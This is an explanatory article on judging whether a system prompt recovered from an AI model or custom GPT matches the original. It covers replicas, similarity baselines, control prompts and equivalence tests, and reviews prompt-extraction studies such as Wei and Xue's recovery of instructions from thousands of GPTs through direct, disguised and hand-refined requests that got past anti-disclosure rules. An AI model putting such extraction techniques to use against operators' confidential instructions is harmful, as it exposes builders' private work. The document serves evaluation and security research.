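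Li and colleagues also tested six agents that operate screens: two on phones, two on the web and two on desktop computers. On the 100 web tasks, they compared the replicas with the original agents on both the text the model wrote internally and the action the agent finally took. All the rival recovery methods produced replicas with fairly similar text, but most of those replicas failed completely to match the actions. Only the replicas from Li and colleagues' own method matched a substantial share of the actions.

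The prompt for AppAgent, one of the phone agents, for example, defines the commands it can use, such as tap(5), which taps the screen element numbered 5, and a swipe with a direction and a distance. One rival method recovered only a sentence about an AI assistant that helps with various tasks. A replica given that sentence can still write sensibly about how to change a phone's settings, because the underlying model already contains information about how phones work. But the sentence doesn't include the commands, so the replica has no basis for outputting tap(5). Li and colleagues' method recovered text that listed the tap, typing, long-press and swipe commands.

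Some of the failures may therefore be failures of form, where the replica chose the right step but expressed it in a way that the target's software couldn't use. For someone who wants a working copy this makes no difference. For someone judging a recovered text, it means that a score of zero on actions may reflect missing command names and not a misunderstanding of the task. The measure was also a recall, so it wouldn't penalise a replica for taking extra steps. (Some work, including this study, also scores a recovered text by how useful it is to an attacker, which is a separate matter from likeness.)

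Li and colleagues attribute the similar text to the underlying model's understanding of the task. Research on the variety of models' answers supports this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked many models each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times. In 79% of the pairings of a model with a question, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models.

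The question affects similarity even more than the model does. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2025 data. Answers to different questions had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same question that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that high similarity shows a collapse of ideas, but not the similarity itself. In their own sample, answers from one model to one question averaged 0.805.

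None of these studies varied hidden instructions, and the exact values depend on the embedding model. Still, they suggest that a replica with a worthless prompt could score 0.7 or 0.8 on many questions. Scores for matching actions aren't inflated in this way when the commands are specific to the agent, because the model can't guess them from the question. If an agent's only actions are common ones with obvious names, such as a web search, even a replica with a poor prompt might match quite well.

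### Two composite scores and how their makers checked them

Some studies combine several measures into one verdict. In PRSA, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Yang and colleagues compare answers in three ways. Semantic similarity is the cosine of their embeddings. Syntactic similarity compares the grammatical structure of their sentences, and structural similarity compares statistical distributions that describe how the texts are built. The researchers then divide each result by how similar the target's own answers are to each other:

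score = mean similarity of replica to target / mean similarity of target to itself

With the values 0.72 and 0.80 used above, the score would be 0.90. This is a sensible correction, because it doesn't blame the replica for variation in the target. (The formula as printed divides by zero for the last of the target's answers. Its scaling factor fits the ratio given here, so this is probably a misprint.)

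A recovered prompt counts as a success if it scores at least 0.75 on semantics, 0.75 on syntax and 0.9 on structure. By this standard, PRSA succeeded on 46% of the GPT-4 prompts bought from a marketplace and on 52% of 100 custom GPTs. Requiring all three scores is stricter than averaging them, but none of them specifically measures decisions. Replica A would probably pass, since its sentence has almost the same words and grammar as the target's. Replica B, which follows the rule, could fail on syntax.

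The verdicts don't always follow from the published scores either. For the custom GPT called Math, the paper marks one rival method as a success although it averaged 0.68, 0.63 and 0.81, below all three thresholds. It marks another as a failure although its averages were higher, at 0.70, 0.71 and 0.93. The first method's results varied widely between attempts, so the researchers may have counted its best one. That would be reasonable for showing that a prompt can leak, but someone judging a particular recovered text needs that text's own score.

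Code needs a different measure. *AgentXRay* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct the chain of roles and tools inside an agent system from its inputs and outputs, which are mostly programs. It compares the code without running it, because running every program would take substantial resources and many need a particular environment. Half of the score is for similar logic, such as loops, conditions and calculations, 30% is for the meaning of names and comments, and 20% is for how the program is divided into functions and classes. The best version of the method averaged 0.426 out of 1 across five fields, against 0.339 for the strongest alternative.

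To check the score, three people rated the similarity of 30 pairs of outputs without seeing the computed values. The rank correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.80. Pairs with higher scores tended to look more alike to people, but there must have been many exceptions, and with only 30 pairs, the true relation could be weak or strong. The raters agreed with each other only moderately (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which limits how closely any score could match their ratings.

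A rank correlation supports using the score to rank reconstructions, but it doesn't show what a value of 0.426 means or whether two programs with a high score would do the same thing. Shi and colleagues call the score a proxy, not a guarantee that the code behaves correctly. Suppose one program grants a refund when the number of days is at most 30, and another grants it when the number is at least 30. Even if the programs were otherwise identical, they would make opposite decisions for every customer except those who come back on day 30.

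## Setting baselines and deciding whether the match is good enough

A similarity of 0.85 between two assistants' answers could indicate a good match or a poor one, depending on the baselines. When Chen and colleagues ran a prompt and a paraphrase of it on Claude, the answers to MMLU questions had an average similarity of 0.94, but a prompt for a different task still scored about 0.85 on the same questions. To interpret a score, the tester needs to know how similar the target's answers are to each other, and how similar they are to the answers of an assistant with the wrong instructions.

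### The ceiling, the floor and the rescaled score

The *ceiling* is the target's self-agreement. The tester puts each question to the target at least twice, in separate conversations, and averages the similarity between its answers. Even a perfect replica would normally score no higher. The *floor* is the similarity between the target and an assistant that has the replica's model, tools and settings but runs on a control prompt. The rescaled score places the replica between them:

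score = (replica − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 0.90, the floor 0.70 and the replica's similarity to the target 0.85, the score is

(0.85 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

The replica is three quarters of the way from the control to the target. A rule affects this score only as much as the chosen questions depend on that rule, so the score may differ from the share of recovered instructions that are right.

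The same replica would score very differently on other scales. Yang and colleagues divide by the ceiling alone, which would give the replica 0.94 but would also give the control prompt 0.78. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), a study of language models and brain data, points out that a ceiling includes its own baseline, so a percentage of the ceiling isn't a percentage of the possible improvement over that baseline. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On that scale, the replica would get 0.50, but the target compared with itself would get only 0.67, so the scale penalises a replica for the target's own randomness.

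Subtracting a floor can change a result completely. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, gave tool-using models the same tasks in different languages and compared the sequences of tools they called. They ran every task twice in each language to get a ceiling. At temperature zero, four large models kept 71% to 73% of their self-agreement when the language changed. The researchers then measured a floor by shuffling the sequences, so that they were comparing sequences for different tasks. These still had an average similarity of 0.561, since there were only five tools and most sequences were short. With the models' average similarities of 0.606 between languages and 0.837 within one, the rescaled score is

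(0.606 − 0.561) / (0.837 − 0.561) ≈ 0.16

Mukherjee and colleagues report 15% to 18%, depending on the model.

Their data also show that the correction is fragile when the floor is high. On one benchmark, a smaller model had a floor of 0.947 and a similarity between languages of 0.950, so an error of 0.005 in the floor would have been enough to move its agreement from above chance to below. A tester should therefore publish the ceiling, floor and raw similarity alongside the rescaled score. It's also safer to average each of the first three over all questions before dividing, because a single question whose floor and ceiling are almost equal can produce an enormous ratio.

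The ceiling, which is the target's agreement with itself, falls as the target's outputs become more random. For Gemma-3-27B, one of the four models, self-agreement fell from 0.91 at temperature zero to 0.80 at temperature 0.5, while similarity between languages stayed at 0.67 to 0.68. As a share of the ceiling, that similarity therefore rose from 73% to 83%. In the same way, a replica of an erratic assistant can score higher relative to its ceiling than an equally good replica of a steady one.

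The ceiling must also be measured on the target, because the replica may be much more consistent. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared people with AI simulations of them. On a personality questionnaire, the simulations built from interviews repeated their own answers 92% of the time, while the people repeated theirs only 58% of the time when asked again two weeks later. If the ceiling were set at 92%, a simulation that matched a person's answers 58% of the time would look like a failure, even though people matched their own answers no more often.

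Floors taken from other studies are no better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) measured the similarity between a model's answers about different categories of moral situation. The average was 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, so a similarity of 0.65 would be above the floor for Gemma and below it for Qwen. The tester has to measure the floor with the same questions, model and similarity measure used to score the replica.

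### Choosing the control prompt

The choice of floor can determine the conclusion, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they reanalysed the data on the variety of models' answers. Only about 1 in 2,000 pairs of answers to unrelated questions had a similarity above 0.8, compared with the 20% to 32% already mentioned for pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same question. Some of the original effect remained even with the higher floor, because pairs of answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

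There are four obvious controls for a replica. The table shows invented floors for the hardware shop's assistant, with the ceiling still at 0.90 and the replica still at 0.85.

| Control prompt | Floor | Rescaled score | What a high score would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.65 | 0.80 | The text reproduces some effect of the target's instructions |
| Instructions for an unrelated task | 0.70 | 0.75 | The text describes roughly the right task |
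| Public name and description only | 0.80 | 0.50 | The text adds something to what the shop tells everybody |
| Independently written prompt for the same task | 0.84 | 0.17 | The text resembles this shop's instructions in particular |

An unrelated prompt can be a weaker baseline than no prompt at all. If a customer asks about a drill, a model without instructions gives ordinary advice, but one instructed to write sea shanties may produce a shanty, which is even less like the target's answer. A control prompt on a related subject avoids this. *Task–Specificity Score* (2026), which measures how much instructions matter in training data, has a model write alternative instructions that stay on the same general topic but ask for a different type of output. Those alternatives are single sentences of at most 25 words, but a control for a system prompt should be about as long and detailed as the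 recovered text, since length and layout can affect the answers on their own.

Only the independently written prompt helps show whether a replica behaves like the original because it has the same instructions or just because it has the same purpose. Anyone who writes a prompt for a hardware shop's stock assistant will tell it to answer questions about products and prices and stay on topic. A replica with those instructions would get most everyday answers right. The recovered text should be judged on what it adds to those instructions, such as the threshold of five for offering a reservation.

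The person who writes this control should know the assistant's purpose and public description but must not have seen the recovered text. The control should also include anything obvious from a few of the assistant's answers, such as the three-sentence limit. Otherwise the replica may beat the control only because it gives shorter answers.

One such control may be unusually good or bad, and the rescaled score is sensitive to this. If the floor in the last row were 0.83, the score would be 0.29, and if it were 0.85, the score would be zero. Using several controls gives a firmer result. Suppose 19 people each write a prompt, and the replica built from the recovered text matches the target better than all 19 controls. If the recovered text were just another attempt at the same job, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching best. Nineteen prompts from one language model would be weaker evidence,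 because they would probably all be similar.

### A large study with a control prompt

Chen and colleagues built a control into their method for detecting copied prompts. For each of their eight benchmarks, the original prompt ran on one of four model families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen), and its paraphrase, which played the part of the stolen copy, ran on the same family or another. This gives 16 pairings per benchmark, 128 comparisons and 288,000 answers in total. For each question, they calculated

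gap = sim(original, suspect) − sim(original, unrelated)

This gap is the numerator of the rescaled score. Without a ceiling, it can show whether the suspect is closer to the original than the control is, but not how close the copy came to the best possible result.

They summarised each comparison by its AUC. Suppose, for example, that the copy's similarities on three questions are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the unrelated prompt's are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70. If each value from one list is paired with each value from the other, the copy's value is higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

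| Suspect runs on | Original runs on the same family | Original runs on another family |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.967 | 0.845 |
| GPT | 0.875 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek | 0.867 | 0.681 |
| Qwen | 0.796 | 0.665 |
| Mean | 0.876 | 0.725 |

The drop from 0.876 to 0.725 is a good reason to find out which model the target uses before building a replica. The suspect's model accounted for about 16% of the variation in AUC, compared with 5% for the original's model. Chen and colleagues tested four mid-tier commercial models, but not the largest ones.

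SST-2 had the lowest AUCs, apart from the contract benchmark, which had loaded the wrong data. In SST-2, the model classifies sentences as positive or negative and often answers in fewer than 50 tokens. The AUC was 0.239 with the original on Claude and the copy on GPT, and 0.264 with the copy on DeepSeek. Both are below 0.5, the value expected from guessing. In the GPT case, the unrelated prompt's results were higher than the copy's about three times out of four, so a tester would have concluded with some confidence that the prompt had not been copied.

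Chen and colleagues conclude that answers must be longer than 50 tokens for the method to work across model families. But originals on GPT gave AUCs of 0.861 to 0.991 on the same benchmark when the copy ran on another family, so short answers can't be the whole explanation. Claude's unusual concise format, which they also mention, is probably part of it. When an answer contains little more than a label, its format is most of what an embedding can reflect. (Three more failures involved news summaries, where pairs of models differed in style.)

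One limit of these results is that the unrelated prompts shared the originals' field but not their task. The medical control, for example, was a prompt for designing teaching modules. Chen and colleagues rightly call this more conservative than a control from another field. An independently written prompt for the same task, answering medical exam questions, would be a stricter control because it would very probably be closer to the original. The study didn't include such a prompt, so its AUCs don't show how often the method would mistake a competitor's own work for a copy.

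They did try a more distant control, taken from a different benchmark, and report a mean AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.876 for the usual control. The 0.793 probably covers all pairings of models, and the 0.876 only those within one family. The lowest result they give for the distant control, 0.651, is the same as that benchmark's average over all 16 pairings. The usual control's mean over all pairings was 0.763, slightly below the distant control's, as one would expect because a more distant control should be easier to tell from a copy.

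The other limit is that the study starts from a known original. Someone with a recovered text has the reverse problem, because they know the target runs on the original but not whether their text matches it. The calculation is the same either way, but only the original's owner knows exactly which task the control should avoid or share. The copies in the study were also deliberate paraphrases that kept the original's instructions, so high AUCs on them don't show that the method would detect a missing rule.

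### Testing for a difference

A *permutation test* can show whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance. Suppose the hardware shop's assistant offers a reservation in all three of its answers to a question, and the replica offers one in none of its three. If the two assistants behaved alike, every way of dividing the six answers between them would be equally likely. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, and two of them put all the offers in one group, so a split this complete would occur by chance 10% of the time. Three answers from each assistant are therefore too few to meet the usual 5% standard, even when the assistants disagree completely. With five answers from each, a complete split would occur by chance in 2 of 252 divisions, or 0.8% of the time.

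To combine many questions, the tester needs a single measure of distance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used one to check whether companies that offer access to a model serve the version they advertise. For each question it is

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

where A and B are the two sets of answers. The tester adds up the distances, then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two sets and recalculates. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

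Because the formula includes both assistants' self-agreement, it also detects a replica that is too consistent. In the earlier example, the target's self-agreement was 0.58, and a replica that always offered a reservation exceeded that ceiling by agreeing with the target at a rate of 0.70. The replica's self-agreement is 1, so the distance is 0.58 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.18. A replica that varied in the same way as the target would have a distance of zero.

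Gao and colleagues used 25 questions, with an average of ten answers to each, and had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a watermark to its output. They compared answers by counting the positions at which both had the same token. When they tested 31 commercial services running Llama models, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. This sensitivity is useful for checking a supplier, but it is a drawback when testing a recovered prompt, because a replica with perfect instructions could fail if its server runs the model slightly differently.

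A more useful test is whether the recovered text does better than the control. For each question, the tester subtracts the control's similarity to the target from the replica's to get the replica's lead. If the recovered text were no better than the control, swapping their labels would make no difference on average. The tester therefore swaps the labels on randomly chosen questions, recalculates the average lead, and repeats this thousands of times. If the actual average lead exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, that is good evidence that the recovered text adds something, but it doesn't show that the replica is close enough to the target.

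### Testing for equivalence

A test that finds no difference between two assistants does not show that they are equivalent, because a small enough test will find no difference between almost any two. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) uses a typical argument for accepting a replica. The researchers rebuilt Google's Gemini CLI agent so that they could change its tools, found that the copy solved nearly the same share of tasks as the original, and concluded that it was accurate because the difference was within the expected random variation. The copy may well be good, but the greater the random variation, the larger the real difference this argument would allow.

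An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the replica and the original differ, the reverse of an ordinary significance test. Before collecting any answers, the tester chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. The data must then rule out both that the replica scores lower than the original by at least δ and that it scores higher by at least δ. Each possibility gets its own test, so the method is usually called two one-sided tests. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend reporting the result as a confidence interval. At the 5% level, the two assistants are equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

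Suppose the replica falls short of the ceiling by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across questions, and the tester set δ at 0.08.

| Questions | 90% interval for the shortfall | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.08? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.020 to 0.120 | No | Not shown |
| 40 | 0.018 to 0.082 | Yes | Not shown |
| 100 | 0.030 to 0.070 | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary test detects no difference with ten questions, and a careless tester would declare a match. With a hundred, the difference is real but smaller than the margin, so the replica passes. More answers to the same ten questions would make each question's result more precise but wouldn't reduce the variation between questions.

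Knopov and Shvai first ran into a similar problem when comparing two training methods. The methods' AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, but two runs of each weren't enough to show equivalence within 0.01. They later calculated that such a test had about a 3% chance of succeeding. For an 80% chance, they would have needed 12 runs of each method, even if the methods were exactly equal. A tester can run a small pilot to estimate how much results vary between questions, then use that to calculate how many questions the full test needs.

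The hardest part is choosing the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set it at 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that small changes in the margin could greatly change how many comparisons counted as equivalent.

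For a replica, the margin should be smaller than the gap between the ceiling and the strictest control. In the invented example, that control was the independently written prompt, which scored 0.84, or 0.06 below the ceiling. A margin of 0.08 would let that prompt pass too, so passing would show only that the replica does the same job as the target. The margin therefore has to be below 0.06. The replica itself falls short of the ceiling by 0.05, so confirming that it is within such a narrow margin would take nearly 400 questions. Finding better questions, as described in an earlier section, is then more efficient than asking more of the same kind.

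A tester who can't justify a particular margin can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. With 40 questions, that margin would be 0.082. Readers can then decide whether a shortfall of that size matters.

### The majority vote

For a yes-or-no decision, Chen and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The tester asks 25 questions, counts those on which the suspect is closer to the original than the control is, and declares a copy if they are more than half. Over all 32,000 question-level comparisons in the study, the copy was closer 78.6% of the time. If the questions are independent, the chance of detecting a copy with *T* questions and a per-question rate *p* is at least

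1 − exp(−2T(p − ½)²)

For T = 25 and p = 0.786, this comes to 0.983. An exact calculation gives more than 0.999.

These figures measure only how often the rule detects real copies. Chen and colleagues expect a suspect with an unrelated prompt to have an average gap of about zero, since it is no closer to the original than the control is. Such a suspect would be closer than the control on roughly half the questions, so requiring only a majority of the 25 would lead to a false accusation about half the time. Requiring at least 18 would reduce false accusations to about 2% if the questions are independent, but would also lower the detection rate to 85%.

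Independence is itself doubtful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that questions from one benchmark are somewhat correlated. If one answer from the copy looks unlike the original because the two models format their answers differently, the next answer probably will too. A common approximation for how many independent votes *k* correlated ones are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models that classified the relation between two sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, against about 94% predicted for independent judges. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found the same with three models that predicted share prices. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and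 the majority was right 59.9% of the time instead of the 64.9% expected from independent votes.

Correlation has the same effect on the 25 questions. The 78.6% rate averages comparisons in which the method worked almost perfectly with others in which it failed. Suppose that each question has a 90% chance of favouring the copy for 80% of copies, and a 33% chance for the other 20%. The average is still 78.6%, but the majority vote detects nearly all of the first group and only about 4% of the second. It therefore detects 81% of copies overall, not 98% or more. The correlation in this example is 0.31, so by the formula above the 25 questions are equivalent to about three independent ones.

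Chen and colleagues argue that enough questions would keep detection reliable under moderate correlation. That is true if the correlation comes from near-duplicate questions and the tester adds different ones, but in this example more questions only make the vote more likely to be wrong about the second group. To measure the vote's reliability, a tester has to try it on many assistants with known prompts, including some with independently written prompts for the same task, and count correctly classified assistants, not questions.

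## A worked case: replicas of custom GPTs in the GPT Store

In a study published in June 2025, Wei and Xue applied most of this procedure to real custom GPTs whose original instructions they never saw. They recovered texts from thousands of GPTs, compared repeated extractions, built replicas and measured how consistent each original GPT's responses were. They didn't use a control prompt, which limits what anyone can conclude from their results.

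The researchers began with a list of 100,000 GPTs, sorted them into three groups by number of conversations, and drew a random sample of 10,000 across the groups. Each stage after the first covered only the GPTs whose instructions were still hidden.

| How they recovered the text | GPTs | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 9,515 | Extracted the text three times from 500 of them |
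| Disguised requests | 161 | Extracted the text repeatedly from all 161 |
| Requests refined by hand | 217 | Built replicas of 50 |
| Text rebuilt from conversation | 107 tried, 54 accepted | Built replicas, then filtered them by score |

An extraction counted as successful if it included OpenAI's fixed opening. The opening is good evidence that the model was copying from its context, but it doesn't show how much of the builder's own text was extracted. By this standard, all the kinds of request together worked on 9,893 GPTs, or 98.9%. (Wei and Xue give 98.8%, apparently because they dropped decimals before adding.) Their figures also imply that all 485 GPTs that withstood direct requests had explicit instructions against disclosure.

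### What repeated extraction showed

For the 500 GPTs, Wei and Xue used three different requests and averaged the similarity between the resulting texts. They report that 80.5% scored above 90% on common subsequence, Jaccard overlap and embedding similarity. An exact share of 500 GPTs can't be 80.5%, which would be 402.5 of them, so the figure may pool the scores from all three measures.

The 161 GPTs that needed disguised requests gave less consistent texts. Embedding similarity exceeded 0.9 for 148 of them, but the common subsequence score exceeded 0.9 for only 111. For at least 37 GPTs, then, the texts agreed closely in meaning but not in wording. Some of these texts may be paraphrases, and others probably differ because one attempt included OpenAI's standard text or left out the builder's protective lines.

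### The premise and the replica test

Wei and Xue used replicas for the 217 texts they had obtained with hand-refined requests. They expected two GPTs with the same instructions and connections to outside services to give nearly identical answers, and inferred that the more alike two GPTs behave, the more alike their instructions are. That doesn't follow, because different instructions can produce similar answers.

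Wei and Xue took their criterion of success from Yang and colleagues, who consider a theft successful if the copy works. But Wei and Xue also conclude that the extracted instructions closely approximate the originals. That conclusion needs stronger evidence, because the test must rule out other reasons why the copy and the original behave similarly.

They picked 50 of the 217 texts at random and built a replica GPT from each, also using the target's name and description. They asked the replica and the target the starter questions from the target's welcome page. For comparison, they also measured the similarity between two answers from the target. They later repeated the test with the texts rebuilt from conversation.

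| Measure | Hand-refined requests: target with itself | Replica with target | Rebuilt from conversation: target with itself | Replica with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subsequence | 0.253 | 0.241 | 0.321 | 0.205 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.329 | about 0.32 | 0.375 | 0.271 |
| Substring match | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.157 | 0.173 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.825 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.768 |

The best part of the design is measuring how closely the target's answers agree with each other. Their common subsequence score is only 0.253, so the replicas' score of 0.241 is better than it looks. Building the replicas as GPTs was also a good choice because it kept the platform the same.

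For the 50 extracted texts, embedding similarity was only 0.011 below the ceiling. With 50 GPTs, that figure is uncertain. The standard deviations were 0.090 for the target with itself and 0.114 for the replica with the target. If these describe variation between GPTs, and the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.090² + 0.114²) / 50) ≈ 0.021

and the 90% interval for the shortfall runs from about −0.023 to 0.045. The replicas could therefore be as good as the original or noticeably worse. Comparing the two scores GPT by GPT would probably give a narrower interval, but Wei and Xue published only the averages.

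The texts rebuilt from conversation did worse, especially on wording. Their replicas reached 95% of the ceiling on embedding similarity but only 64% on common subsequence. The targets in this group also repeated their own wording more than the other group's did (0.321 against 0.253), possibly because their instructions prescribe fixed phrases or layouts, which a text rebuilt from conversation would easily omit.

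Wei and Xue's written account doesn't always match their tables. They report that the substring score improved by 0.05 for the extracted texts and 0.16 for the rebuilt ones, but the averages in the tables differ by only 0.005 and 0.016. The tables are internally consistent, so the written figures probably have misplaced decimal points. A rise of 0.16 would have been striking, but the smaller differences are well within random variation. Wei and Xue also write that word overlap fell by more than 0.1 from the first group's replicas, but the tables show falls of that size only from the targets' self-agreement. The rebuilt replicas scored only about 0.04 lower than the first group's on common subsequence and 0.05 lower on Jaccard overlap.

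The substring score counts a pair of answers as a match only if one contains the whole of the other. Two long answers written afresh would almost never match this way, so many of the roughly 15% of pairs that did were probably short fixed replies. A match is good evidence for the recovered text if the instructions prescribe the reply, but a replica with any instructions would match on a refusal or an error message that the platform produces. Wei and Xue don't separate these two cases.

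### What the missing control could change

The starter questions make the lack of a control especially serious. OpenAI advises builders to choose a few realistic ones that reflect the GPT's intended use. Suppose a GPT called Dinner Planner has the starter question "Plan a week of vegetarian dinners for two". The question already contains the task, so ordinary ChatGPT would write a seven-dinner plan, and so would a replica with almost any sensible instructions. The public name and description may also have helped the replicas match the originals, since OpenAI advises builders to explain in the description what the GPT is for and what tasks it helps with.

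Nobody knows what a control would have scored, but the rescaled score can be calculated for several assumed floors. For a floor of 0.50, the extracted texts get

(0.814 − 0.50) / (0.825 − 0.50) = 0.314 / 0.325 ≈ 0.97

| Assumed floor | Extracted with hand-refined requests | Rebuilt from conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.43 |

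With a floor of 0.50, both groups did well. With a floor of 0.78, the extracted texts would still add something to the public information, but the rebuilt ones would be worse than leaving the instructions out. The same published averages are compatible with both situations. (The two groups could also have different floors.)

A floor of 0.50 is probably too low. Schaeffer and colleagues and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* report similarities of 0.70 to 0.75 between answers to the same question that contain different ideas or come from different models. Chen and colleagues found a floor of about 0.85 on MMLU, but they averaged three answers. If single answers agree at 0.825, as Wei and Xue's did, that floor corresponds to roughly 0.75 for single answers. These studies used different questions and embedding models, so they can't establish the floor in this case, but they suggest that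 one between 0.70 and 0.78 is plausible enough to worry about.

If the floor is 0.78, the top of that range, having only 50 GPTs leaves serious uncertainty. The floor would be 0.045 below the ceiling, and the interval for the shortfall also extends to about 0.045. The results would then barely exclude the possibility that the extracted texts added nothing to the public name and description.

The starter questions also can't show whether a recovered text lacks the builder's protective lines, because a question about vegetarian dinners doesn't trigger them. Asking both GPTs an ordinary question about their instructions would have been more informative. If the target declined and the replica answered, the extracted text would probably be missing a protective line.

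### What the filter accepted

Because the rebuilt texts had scored lower, Wei and Xue filtered them. They used the mean and standard deviation of the target's embedding similarity to itself to set a reference range, and rejected any text whose replica fell outside it. This left 54 of the 107 texts.

They don't state the width of the range. With a mean of 0.808 and a standard deviation of 0.149, a range of one standard deviation either side would be

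0.808 ± 0.149 = 0.659 to 0.957

A replica that scored 0.66 would pass, although that score is far below the ceiling and below every floor in the table except 0.50. An average pair of answers from two different models in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* would also pass. Read literally, the rule would reject a replica that scored 0.97 because it was too similar to its target. A threshold of two standard deviations would accept anything above 0.51.

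The number of accepted texts suggests that Wei and Xue used something else. If the replicas' scores followed a bell curve with the reported mean of 0.768 and standard deviation of 0.139, about 75 of the 107 would fall within one standard deviation of the reference. Accepting only 54 would require a range of about 0.10 either side. They may also have calculated a separate range for each GPT from its own answers. An erratic GPT would then have a wide range, and a poor replica of it would be accepted more easily than a poor replica of a consistent one.

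Yang and colleagues were more explicit about where their thresholds came from and what they were meant to separate. In the 2024 version of their study, experts and ChatGPT labelled pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent. The researchers then tried thresholds in steps of 0.05 and chose the combination that best reproduced the labels: 0.6 for semantic similarity, 0.75 for syntax and 0.9 for structure. This combination matched 98.2% of the labels, but that figure overstates its accuracy because ChatGPT's labels were themselves only about 95% accurate.

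Wei and Xue's filter has no baseline scores from replicas with worthless instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues write that "a similarity threshold without a null distribution is not a measurement", and those scores would be the null distribution here. Without them, the filter shows only that the 54 "reconstructed" instructions made a GPT answer its starter questions roughly as the target did. Some may be close to the originals, and others may be competent guesses at a prompt for the same job.

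The 53 rejected texts are just as hard to interpret. In their analysis of defences, Wei and Xue report that only 2.5% of the 2,157 GPTs with protective instructions revealed nothing about them. That is about 53 GPTs, which matches the number of rejected texts. But a replica can also fail for other reasons, such as missing files, which Yang and colleagues blame for some of their failures. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a GPT protected its instructions.

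### The same study, redesigned

Nobody can repeat the original test exactly, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the last custom GPTs on April 3, 2026. It automatically moved GPTs on retired models to newer ones, so the same instructions may now produce different answers. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create GPTs on October 26, 2026, though some GPTs there can stay in use until February 11, 2027. The retirement of custom GPTs applies to all ChatGPT plans, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, which recommends plugins as replacements. A plugin combines instructions with reference files and connected apps, so a replica would have to match those too, but the design below would work for plugins or for assistants on another platform.

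The most useful change would be to recruit developers who agree to supply their original instructions. They should come from all three popularity groups and have instructions of different lengths, because Wei and Xue found that many GPTs had instructions only a few characters long, and a replica of such a GPT proves very little. Developers who agree may be less protective of their instructions than the rest, so some should add a rule against disclosure before the test. One person should keep the originals, and the people who recover the texts and score the answers shouldn't see them until the scores are final.

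For each target, the testers build several replicas on the same model:

| Instructions in the replica | What the replica is for |
|---|---|
| The developer's original | Shows how much similarity the set-up itself loses |
| The recovered text | The text under test |
| Public name and description only | Shows how much comes from public information |
| An independent prompt for the same purpose | The strictest control |
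| The original with one rule removed or reversed | Shows whether the test can detect a known error |

Only a study that has the original instructions can include the first and last of these. If a replica with the developer's own instructions scores 0.05 below the target's self-agreement, that 0.05 shouldn't be attributed to errors in the recovered text. If removing a rule from the original doesn't change the score, researchers can't use the questions to tell whether the recovered text contains that rule.

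The starter questions should stay so that the results can be compared with those from 2024, but the testers should score them separately. The testers add diagnostic questions for each rule in the recovered text. The developers write further questions for the rules they consider most important, without revealing the rules, which can expose any that are missing from the recovered text. The testers ask every assistant each question at least five times, each time in a new conversation. They record decisions, such as whether the assistant refused or asked for more details, and calculate embedding similarity separately.

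They also set the margin before collecting the main results. Suppose a pilot finds a ceiling of 0.825 and a score of 0.78 for the strictest control. A margin of 0.02 would be less than half the gap between them. With Wei and Xue's standard deviations and independent scores, they would need about 450 GPTs for an 80% chance of confirming that perfect replicas are within that margin. If a target's self-agreement and its replica's score have a correlation of 0.7, comparing them GPT by GPT would reduce this to about 145.

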